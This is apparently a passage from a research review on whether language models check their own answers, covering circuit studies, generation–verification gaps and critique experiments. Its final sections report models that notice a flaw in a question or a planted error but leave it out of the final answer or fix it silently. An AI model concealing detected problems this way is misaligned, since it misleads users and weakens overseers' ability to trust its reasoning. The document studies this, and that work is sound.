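*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that judges its own attempts at CountDown, a puzzle in which three or four numbers must be combined to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and the right format. The trained model lists its attempts and marks each with "(not 28)" or "(this works)", so the researchers knew exactly where it gave its verdict.

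Because the prompt contains the target, the model could recognise a solution by comparing its latest result with that number. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads placed at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had found a solution. When they disabled those heads, the model almost always failed to accept correct solutions. After an attempt that came to 28, it wrote "not 28" and kept searching.

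Disabling only three of these attention heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. The researchers chose these three because their outputs should strongly activate the parts of later feed-forward blocks that raise the probability of words such as "success" and "correct". With the three heads disabled, most of those parts became nearly inactive. Disabling the feed-forward parts directly lowered the model's confidence that a solution worked but usually left its verdict unchanged, so the heads must also affect the verdict in other ways.

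*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a drop in performance after disabling a head proves little by itself. Researchers also need to ensure they remove only that head's contribution, compare it with similar heads, and use data that wasn't used to choose it. Lee and colleagues removed each head's own output weights and compared their sets with random sets of the same size. Their choice of the three heads is less secure, because they added heads until the intervention worked, and other ways of scoring the heads led to different sets that also disabled verification. They therefore describe the three heads as a critical component, not the full circuit.

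The experiment also used only problems where the model had found and accepted a solution (300 in total), and disabling the heads made it reject that solution. The model may reject by default when it doesn't detect a match, so the result doesn't show which components, if any, detect a wrong attempt.

CountDown's heads, much like the consistency heads, compare two numbers in the text. Matching the target is part of what makes a CountDown attempt correct, but in Jane's problem a match between the sum and the final answer is only a surface cue, because both can be wrong. A comparison that takes place inside the model and affects its verdict may therefore count as checking or not, depending on what the model compares the answer with.

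Even in CountDown, the check is partial. In Lee and colleagues' example, the model writes 40 − 14 − 20 = 10 − 20 = −10, although the correct result is 6. It marks the attempt "(not 28)", which is true of both −10 and 6, and moves on without correcting the arithmetic. If a similar error had produced 28, it would presumably have passed a comparison with the target.

Many tasks don't state the target in the prompt, so the model would have to check against its general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that it uses similar internal signals there, but did not test this. They tested a larger general model, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, on CountDown. Disabling 351 of its 1,920 attention heads often made it reject a correct attempt at first. But it then wrote "Wait", rechecked the attempt and accepted it, so it evidently had other ways to recognise a solution.

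### Heads that appear during training

Reinforcement learning on CountDown seems to have strengthened a comparison that the model could already make and concentrated it in fewer heads. When Lee and colleagues showed the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples, it could also do the task, and disabling the heads that attend to the target blocked its verification. Disabling the three heads from layer 17 had only a partial effect in the original model.

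Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits from before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and looked for attention heads that were active only afterwards. Training on worked solutions added many such heads. About half appeared in the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, activated fewer heads at a time and later dropped many of them, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward.

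Disabling some of the new heads had mixed effects. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell from 26.6% to 16.6% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while a 7-billion-parameter one rose from 40% to 53.3% on the 2024 AIME. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the scores changed by three and four problems respectively.

It is hard to say whether any of these heads check answers. Park, Jeong and Kang studied problem solving in general. They found the circuits by contrasting how two models began their answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" from a reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" from a baseline model. A head that helped produce the reasoning model's style would show up in this comparison even if it contributed nothing to the reasoning.

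### Error signatures that differ between tasks

If models registered errors in one general way, different kinds of mistake might leave similar traces in the computation. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced its feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are trained to give nearly the same outputs using only a few active features at a time. People can often tell what a feature represents, such as multiplication.

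For each step of the model's written reasoning, the researchers drew a graph of how the input tokens and features influenced one another and the output. They summarised each graph with statistics such as the number of active features and the density of the connections, then trained a separate classifier to recognise wrong steps from those statistics. They did this for Boolean logic, arithmetic expressions and school word problems from GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

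| Training data | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The classifiers worked best on the kind of task they were trained on. When trained on arithmetic and tested on word problems, which also involve arithmetic, or the reverse, they did little better than chance. A single classifier could learn all three kinds of error when trained on examples of each, so the signatures differ between tasks but are compatible.

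This is evidence against a single error pattern in the computation that produces a step. It is weaker evidence about how a model evaluates the step afterwards, when Kumaran and colleagues found their signal. As with a probe, the model may not use what the classifier detects.

The score of 0.92 overstates how useful the classifier is in practice, because wrong steps are rare and catching 95% of the arithmetic errors would also mean flagging 37% of the correct steps. The comparison may also understate how well probes can work. Zhao and colleagues' linear probe reached only 0.54 on arithmetic, but it used activations averaged over a whole step. Sun and colleagues' detectors used the activations at the equals sign and did far better on their own sums, which suggests that averaging hides much of the signal.

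A program could check each step of the Boolean and arithmetic problems, but for the GSM8K word problems the researchers used a larger Llama model as the judge and reviewed a substantial share of its labels by hand. On those problems, the classifier therefore partly learned to predict what another model would call an error.

In one case, Zhao and colleagues used a graph to repair a mistake. While working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that a feature behind an error signature can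 cause the error, but the researchers had to identify the problem and choose the fix themselves.

### Larger models that judge other texts

Circuit studies from 2026 have moved on to larger models, mostly models that grade text written by others. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) asked whether such a model identifies a defect or merely gives a rating that fits the patterns in its training data. They studied two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned to rate texts from 1 to 5. They had GPT-4o insert small errors into news summaries, such as a changed name or number or a wrong preposition, and patched activations from the model's run on the correct summary into its run on the flawed one.

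For names and numbers, the attention that mattered was concentrated at the changed word, in the middle layers. Vasava and Jiang interpret this as the model retrieving the corresponding detail from the article. For prepositions, the attention spread to the next few words, as expected if the model was examining the grammar. The information reached the end of the prompt at around layers 13 to 15 of 32, and the rating formed at layer 25 in one model and 26 in the other.

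Looking up a name in the article would be a real check, since the article determines whether the summary is accurate. But the location of the effect is only indirect evidence of a lookup, because a name that seemed unlikely in its sentence could also produce an effect at that word. Vasava and Jiang also kept only the pairs in which the planted error changed the rating, so their account doesn't cover errors the judges missed.

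Most of this circuitry existed before anyone trained the models as judges. The unmodified Llama 3 8B passed the information along in a similar way and reached a rating at layer 28, two layers later than the judge trained from it.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, which of two chatbot replies is better, and how many stars a Yelp review deserves. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the judgment. In Gemma 3 27B, five edges were enough for comparing chatbot replies.

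Feldhus and colleagues asked models for the same judgments as ratings and as categories such as yes or no. The circuits for the two formats shared a core in the middle and late layers, which the researchers call the Latent Evaluator, then split into separate branches that produce the requested kind of answer. This split could explain why model judges contradict themselves. Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers attribute such conflicts to the branches and think the underlying judgment is more stable.

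Disabling the shared core ruined the models' judgments. In four of the five models, it hurt performance on most knowledge questions no more than disabling random components of the same number and type, and often much less. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78% to 48% when the core was disabled, and to about 20% when random components were. Gemma 3 12B was the exception, with accuracy falling from 79% to 18% without the core and to 56% without random components. In most of these models, the core seems fairly specific to judging.

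That work could still be either checking or critic imitation. The same core is used to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which doesn't depend on the reader, and to predict the stars on a Yelp review, which record a customer's opinion. It is also used to judge which reply is better, which largely means predicting what people would prefer. A core that serves such different tasks may estimate how favourable a verdict should be from whatever evidence is available. Feldhus and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges often rely on the length of a reply or how positive it sounds. A circuit that measured only length would also be internal, and disabling it would also ruin the verdicts, so neither property shows that a circuit is checking.

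## When a model judges better or worse than it answers

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, and researchers have mostly done it for simple tasks. An easier approach is to give a model the same question twice, once to answer and once with a proposed answer to judge, and compare the scores. The difference is called the generation–verification gap. If a model can judge answers that it could not have produced, it may have a separate way of checking them. That inference depends heavily on how researchers measure the two abilities.

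### Measuring the gap

Davidson and colleagues define the gap for questions about facts. Generation accuracy, *U*_G, is the average probability that the model gives the right answer. Verification accuracy is

*U*_V = (1 − *α*) × (share of right answers accepted) + *α* × (share of wrong answers rejected)

where *α* is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. A model can score well here by always giving the commoner verdict, so they subtract what that would earn:

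*U*_V′ = *U*_V − max(*α*, 1 − *α*)

OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was asked for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If half of the proposed scores are wrong, *U*_V is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.84, and *U*_V′ is 0.34. If only one in ten is wrong, *U*_V is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.808, and *U*_V′ is −0.092. In the second case the model does worse than a program that accepts everything, even though it accepts right scores and rejects wrong ones at the same rates as in the first.

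Verification can still be useful when a model's own answers are right only about half the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model accepts 80% of right claims, rejects 88% of wrong ones, and judges each claim independently, it accepts only the right claim 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2% of the time. It accepts both 10% of the time and neither 18%.

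In self-critique, the model judges its own answers, so *α* equals 1 − *U*_G. Davidson and colleagues then define the gap as verification accuracy minus *U*_G, without correcting for guessing. A model that accepts all its own answers has a gap of zero. But if a model answers correctly 10% of the time and rejects all its answers, 90% of its verdicts are correct, so it has a gap of 0.8 without checking anything.

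### Facts, calculations and matters of taste

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between judging and answering. A factual gap is the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it. A computational gap arises because some problems, such as a large sudoku, seem much harder to solve than to check. An aesthetic gap arises when people can admire Shakespeare but not write like him. Models too sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it.

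Checking an answer means something different for calculations, isolated facts and matters of taste. A model can test a calculation it has never seen, for instance by casting out nines. It can check an isolated fact only against what it learned in training, unless it can look the fact up. A matter of taste may have no correct answer apart from what people prefer, in which case judging it mostly means predicting what the critic would say.

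### Learning facts that nobody had reviewed

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, including one about the cure Hoibalbali, with 25 in each of six subjects such as medicine and politics. They used four model families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), each in two sizes, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

After each pass through the training text, which contained no questions, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, to judge the right cure, and to judge false pairings such as Hoibalbali for malaria. They asked each yes-or-no question two ways, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not do well just by agreeing. The models could write out some reasoning first. To check that training had not damaged the models, the researchers also asked about real facts, and those scores hardly changed.

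Every model learned to verify facts before it learned to produce them. For a while, a model could verify facts well above chance but produce almost none of them. This gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi-4 model had one throughout. The training loss fell smoothly and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost the ability to produce the invented answers. Their ability to verify those answers declined more slowly and levelled off well above their ability to produce them, particularly in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

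In a third phase, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training the models on the new versions. The models almost entirely switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to judge the answers, they still confirmed the old one as well as the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

The models had no reviews of these facts to copy. They also cannot simply have worked out their own answer and compared it with the proposed one, because early in training they could not yet produce the answer. This favours some kind of checking. But in the third phase the models accepted both the old answer and the current one, which looks more like recognising familiar statements than testing them. A model that looked up the current answer and compared it with the proposal should reject the old one.

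Two details of the experiment complicate this. First, a disease can have two cures, and the new text didn't state that the old answer was wrong, so accepting both isn't necessarily a mistake. Second, the false pairings combined an invented name with a real one. A model could reject "Hoibalbali cures malaria" because the two names had never appeared together, or even because only one was familiar, without remembering which invented cure belonged to which invented disease.

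A single stored association could in fact produce all three results. Suppose the model holds a strength for each possible answer, writes the strongest one, and accepts any proposal with a strength above 0.2. With made-up numbers:

| Stage | Strength of Hoibalbali | Strength of the best other answer | Answer given | Verdict on Hoibalbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.3 | 0.5 | another | accept |
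| Later in training | 0.9 | 0.5 | Hoibalbali | accept |
| After unrelated training | 0.4 | 0.5 | another | accept |
| After the fact changes | 0.6 | 0.9 (the new answer) | the new answer | accept |

Here the model can verify an answer before it can produce it, and keeps that ability longer, because an answer doesn't need to be as strong to be accepted as it does to be preferred to every alternative. Verification involves no separate procedure. If this account is right, then early in training the model should also accept the wrong answer it gives in place of Hoibalbali, since that answer is even stronger. The false pairings did not test this prediction. Gemma's behaviour on quiz questions fits it fairly well, since Gemma confirmed most of its own wrong answers in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

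### GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Outside researchers can't control what the largest commercial models are trained on, so Davidson and colleagues used real facts that receive different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made wrong versions by changing the numbers slightly, for example by shifting an index value by up to 2%.

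The models could neither state nor verify facts about the oldest and least-covered events. With more coverage they could verify the facts but not state them, and with the most coverage they could do both. The experiment with invented facts showed the same order. The table averages the three sets of questions, with the models set to low reasoning and *α* set to one half.

| Model | Gives the right answer | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | *U*_V′ |
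|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 0.23 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 0.13 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 0.17 |

GPT 5.4 Nano shows why the correction for guessing matters. Without it, Nano's gap is 0.39 − 0.00 = 0.39, larger than the full GPT 5.4's 0.28, even though Nano judges worse than a coin flip. The gap is large partly because Nano often refused to answer the open questions, while no model ever refused to give a verdict.

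More reasoning did not help the models recall facts, and it made the GPT models more likely to accept answers, right or wrong. With reasoning set to medium, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of right answers, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%. The written reasoning sometimes shows how a model reached its verdict. In two cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged lottery numbers for reasons that did not depend on the numbers themselves. In one, with numbers from 2002, it noted that it had no database to consult, reasoned that statements in prompts like this one usually match the records, and accepted the numbers. In the other, it reasoned that such old and specific numbers were probably a made-up test, and rejected them.

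Song charts provide a cleaner test of the multi-verse state, because only one song can hold a given rank in a given week. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song held a certain rank in the Billboard Hot 100 in one week, when it had actually held that rank in a nearby week. For comparison, they asked the same question about a random song from the top ten. Both models' odds of correctly rejecting the claim were about 40% lower for the song from the nearby week. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks. Both models evidently recognised that the song had held that rank but didn't always remember in which week.

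### Why the benchmarks disagree

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) brought attention to the idea that models might be worse at judging than at producing. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of them, at least one of the models was better than people at writing a response but worse than people at picking the right one from a list. Because this compares models with people, it doesn't show that either model judged worse than it wrote. The image tests used different models to draw and to judge. The models are also long out of date, but one result explains much of the later disagreement. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were about something else, but did so 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways.

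The wrong answers a model chooses among matter just as much when it judges its own work. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-[In]Correct*, had 14 models, up to GPT-4-turbo, write several answers to each question and then choose the best. The baseline was an answer picked at random from the same set. Choosing gave a statistically significant gain in only two of more than fifty comparisons, both on quiz questions, and the larger was from 53.2% to 56.4%. Llama 2 13B Chat did worse on school mathematics when it chose, falling from 28.3% to 22.8%.

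A model can gain from choosing only when its answers include both right and wrong ones. GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of the mathematics problems right, and choosing among its answers raised that only to 94.3%. Choosing is also harder when the wrong answers are the model's own, because it gave them enough probability to write them. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong quiz answers with right answers to other questions, choosing beat random picking by a wide margin. The models had not changed, so whether a model seems to judge better than it answers depends partly on which answers it chooses from.

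A model can sometimes pick the right answer without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on the answer options alone. It chose correctly 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge where guessing among the ten options would give 10%. On a version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it reached 83%. Surface cues can therefore make a model look much better at judging answers than at producing them.

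Chandak and colleagues avoided this problem by showing a model one option at a time and asking whether it was correct. Verification and generation accuracy were then similar, though small models did worse at verification. But a model got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the wrong ones. If a question has ten options and each verdict has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That is roughly what the largest models scored on MMLU-Pro. So a model could judge nearly every option correctly and still seem no better at judging than at answering.

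A model can also judge and answer with similar accuracy but get different questions right. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% when judging options this way and about 52% when answering freely. But question-by-question agreement between the two results was only modest, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which require a proof. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions, and on most problems it judged more steps correctly than it had written correctly.

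That comparison sets a low bar. A model that accepts every step judges correctly exactly those steps that it got right, so its two shares are equal. In general,

share judged correctly − share got right = share of steps that are caught errors − share that are wrongly rejected

Suppose a proof has ten steps, six of them right. A model that accepts those six and catches one of the four errors judges 70% of the steps correctly, while only 60% were written correctly. This counts as an advantage for verification, even though the model missed three of the four errors. Several weaker models in the study came close to accepting everything. Claude Sonnet 4 also overwhelmingly marked steps as correct, whoever had written them. GPT-5 did much better. Across all three models' solutions, the share of right steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it caught averaged 87%.

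Extra reasoning helped here, unlike with facts. When Pandit and colleagues let OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B reason at length, a score that combines the two shares rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote among several quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. We would expect this if the models were working through the steps, since a model can redo a calculation by reasoning but can't supply a fact it never learned. This result is better evidence of checking than the gap itself, although a model imitating a careful marker at greater length would also have to work through the steps.

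### The same rule in three formats

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models were much better at judging words than listing them, on a task where lack of knowledge can hardly be the problem. They gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had them either list all the words that fit or judge each word separately. They scored both versions with F1, which is high only if a model includes most of the right words and few wrong ones. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.26 for listing and 0.60 for judging. The largest, with 72 billion, scored 0.48 and 0.77.

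They then asked the three smaller models to write the rule as a short computer program, and ran the program on the words. The 3-billion model's score rose to 0.999, far above its score for judging, so its lower scores were not due to lacking the rule. Some of its trouble with listing was clerical, since 42% of the words it wrote weren't on the list. Giving the models a checklist to fill in, instead of asking for a free list, improved their scores, but they remained well below their scores for judging.

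Reasoning before answering nearly removed the gap between listing and judging in newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for listing and 0.93 for judging with reasoning off, and 0.98 for both with it on. A model that reasons can judge each word in turn before listing the ones that fit.

The gap is harder to remove where there is no short rule to apply. Chen and colleagues also had models write tests for programs from descriptions of what the programs should do. Qwen2.5 models that judged programs fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. Most of the faulty tests ran properly but expected the wrong output. Reasoning reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10, but did not help GPT-5.1.

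Writing a good set of tests is a different task from judging one program, just as listing words is a different task from judging one word. The 3-billion model scores differently on listing, judging and writing the rule. It is simpler to suppose that it has one piece of knowledge, which some formats make easier to use than others, than that it has a separate procedure for each task.

### Does a gap show that there is a separate check?

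If a model judges answers better than it produces them, that is only weak evidence that it has a separate procedure for checking. The gap can also come from a single stored association combined with a low threshold for accepting answers, from wrong answers that are implausible, or from a format that makes answering awkward. Some tasks are also easier to judge than to answer, or the reverse, whatever procedure a model uses. Chandak and colleagues give an example where producing is easier. Anyone can draw two networks of dots and lines that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of lines, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be very hard.

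Difficulty also varies within a task. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that success at verification depends on the verifier, the difficulty of the problem, and the capability of the model that wrote the solution. Pandit and colleagues likewise found that errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote solutions, were the easiest to catch. Two models' gaps may therefore differ because of what each had to judge. To compare their ability to check, researchers would need to give both models the same solutions.

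A model may still be checking answers even if it judges no better than it answers, or judges worse. It may detect an error and still accept the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by other models from the same family, and that this tendency grows as the verifier's own solutions become more similar to the ones it is judging. The models may miss mistakes that they would make themselves. But a general tendency to accept answers can also lower a model's accuracy even when it can tell right answers from wrong ones, so d′ is a better measure here than accuracy.

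Training experiments give somewhat better evidence than a single comparison because they show whether answering and judging change together. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes training three sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems, either to answer them or to judge their own answers. Both types of training used the same reinforcement learning method for 1,000 steps. The models then judged another model's solutions.

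| Model | Judging before training | After training to answer | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to answer barely improved judging in the smallest model and made it worse in the middle one. This suggests that judging needs something that practice at answering doesn't reliably provide, which might be a way of checking or a better sense of when to say no. Training to judge used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so saying yes to everything did no better than guessing.

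Learning to judge carried over to answering. On six mathematics tests, the models that had trained only on verdicts averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from smallest to largest. Those that had trained on answering averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest model also needed about a quarter as much text per problem after training to judge. Predicting a marker's habits should not make a model better at mathematics, so the models probably learned something about the problems themselves. The simplest explanation is that they often judged a solution by working the problem out, which is also practice at answering. In that case the models do check solutions, but the check is not independent, because it uses the same procedure that produces their answers.

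A gap between a model's scores for judging and answering can help researchers decide where to look for differences between the two abilities, but a model with only one procedure could produce the same gap. Evidence from inside models, such as the signal at Gemma's line break and the early comparison of digits in small models, can separate the abilities more directly.

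## Errors a model detects but does not state

A model can give a yes-or-no verdict on an answer without naming the fault, as a critique must. It might reject a wrong total without being able to say which digit is wrong, or replace the total without mentioning the error. Researchers have looked for such cases by comparing a model's verdicts with its critiques, and by planting errors in its reasoning to see what it writes next.

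### One model for answers, verdicts and critiques

If one model writes answers and another criticises them, the critic may miss a flaw simply because it has less knowledge encoded in it. Saunders and colleagues (2022) avoided this by training a single network on all the tasks together, so that any information it could use to judge an answer was in principle also available for writing a critique. They did this with five pretrained models of different capability.

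They then put the three abilities on one scale:

- The generator score, G, is the average quality of one answer.
- The discriminator score, D, is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own verdicts. The verdict here is a number, the probability of "yes, this has flaws" divided by the combined probability of yes and no.
- The critique score, C, is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's critiques. The model criticises both answers, a person judges how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

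Both answers are to the same question, so a verdict that reflects only the question's difficulty doesn't help choose between them. This removes one of the problems with Qwen's verdicts in the quiz experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

Suppose a model gets 60% of its sums right. Two attempts at a sum are both right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. Choosing well matters only for the mixed pairs. If the verdicts favour the right answer in three-quarters of them, then

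D = 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.72

and the model gains 12 percentage points over G. If the critiques lead to the right choice in only 60% of the mixed pairs, C is about 0.65. The difference D − C, which Saunders and colleagues call the CD gap, is then 0.07. A positive gap suggests that the model can tell that some answers are worse without being able to show a person why.

### Why critiques trailed verdicts on summaries

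On summaries of a given topic, the gap was positive and stayed roughly constant as models grew. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, but their verdicts also improved and their summaries became harder to fault. The share of summaries in which reviewers found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest.

Saunders and colleagues found that people chose better when they saw eight critiques of each summary than when they saw one, but their choices still seemed to fall short of the model's own verdicts. Showing only one critique per answer therefore does not fully explain why the critiques trailed the verdicts.

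Another comparison used no human judge. The model had to pick the honest summary from a pair in which the other was deliberately misleading. In the first method, it judged the summaries directly. In the second, it wrote several critiques of each summary and relied on the rating it gave the most helpful one. Writing more critiques made the second method more accurate, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the first, possibly because the model rated small, safe complaints as more helpful than serious ones.

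The model may not have detected the flaws it left unstated. Saunders and colleagues themselves suggest that it may have identified from the writing style which reviewer wrote a summary, and learned whose summaries usually had flaws. A verdict based on that cue would often be right, but the model would have no flaw to report. Human ratings were also the measure of quality in the main comparison, and the model had learned its verdicts from the same pool of reviewers, so part of its advantage could come from predicting their judgements well. The comparison with misleading summaries is less open to this objection because the researchers knew which summary was the honest one.

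The training method may also have limited the critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained the model to reproduce reviewers' critiques, and they note that this makes it unlikely to write a critique that no reviewer would have written. If the model detected a flaw that reviewers never mention, it could have lowered its verdict but would have had no examples of how to describe the flaw.

### Why critiques came out ahead on sums

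On three of the four synthetic tasks (addition, alphabetizing words and multiple-choice reading questions), critiques instead led to better choices than verdicts did. Verdicts led to better choices only on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to make every clause of a formula true and a critique names a false clause.

The likely reason is that the critiques had outside help and the verdict did not. On these tasks, a program that knew the right answer replaced the human judge and threw out every invalid critique. The model was therefore not penalized for inventing a flaw in a correct total, and it got full credit for a lucky guess about a digit in a wrong one.

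Suppose the model in the sums example can identify a wrong digit in 80% of its wrong totals. The program rejects every critique of a right total, so the model picks the right answer in those 80% of mixed pairs and in half of the remaining 20%, which is 90% of mixed pairs overall. Then C = 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79, and the gap is −0.07, even though the same network produced both the verdicts and the critiques.

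Saunders and colleagues suspected that the model's verdicts would outperform its critiques on these tasks too if it had to rate its own critiques, but did not test this. The gap shrank with model size on most of the synthetic tasks and grew on the reading questions, so there was no general trend.

### Faulty questions that the answer passes over

Newer models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also look there for errors that the answer omits. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gave models questions that contained a flaw. One question gives the amount of yarn Maria used as both a quarter of a skein and 182 yards, which conflict. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 detected the conflict and settled on an interpretation, but it then answered without telling the user about the conflict. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini also left flaws they had detected out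 of their answers.

A score based only on final answers can miss errors that a model detects but does not state. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven models on faulty requests for recommendations, such as a request for a book with print larger than 12 points when the catalogue doesn't list print sizes. On average, the models pointed out the fault in their final responses in 51.5% of cases. The main scores count only final responses, so the remaining cases could include faults that a model noticed in its reasoning but did not mention.

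These faults were in users' requests, not in the models' own answers. DeepSeek-R1 had already put the conflict over the yarn into words, so it was able to describe it. It may have left the conflict out of its final answer because training usually rewards final answers for completing the task.

### Silent recovery from a planted error

A model can also correct an error without mentioning it. Yee, Li and colleagues (*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, 2024) changed a number in the middle of a model's correct solution to a word problem and had the model continue. They read the continuations and separated open recoveries, where the model pointed out the error, from silent ones, where it reached the right answer without comment.

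Adding 101 to a number instead of 1 made all three models recover more often. GPT-4 made more open recoveries and fewer silent ones. A single error signal would explain this if it had a low threshold for correcting a mistake and a higher one for mentioning it. Claude 3 Opus does not fit that explanation, because its silent recoveries rose sharply while its open ones fell slightly. Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery.

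*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied silent recovery in newer models. It tested Qwen3-4B and three models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. GPT-5 wrote the start of the reasoning and stopped right after an arithmetic mistake, and the model being tested continued from that point.

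In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted reasoning contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model continued with 16 − 6 = 10 and got $20. In its final answer, it used 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves nine eggs and gives $18, but it did not mention the discrepancy with its earlier reasoning.

The R1 models recovered from the error without stating it in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems and corrected it openly in under 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of the GSM8K problems and silently in about 20%. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, it corrected the error openly 81.9% of the time. Therefore, not all reasoning models tend to leave their corrections unstated.

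Even the R1 models could often correct the error openly when prompted to recheck. When Phan and colleagues added the word "Wait" after the planted error, silent recoveries by the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K fell from 74% to 30%, which they attribute to the model fixing the mistake in its reasoning instead. On MATH500, the same addition slightly increased silent recoveries.

### Detecting the error or solving the problem again

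A right answer after wrong reasoning doesn't prove that the model detected the error. The model might have remembered the answer from training, since the test problems are public. It might also have solved the problem again without comparing the two results. The new solution would be the same whether the earlier reasoning was right or wrong, so it doesn't check that reasoning.

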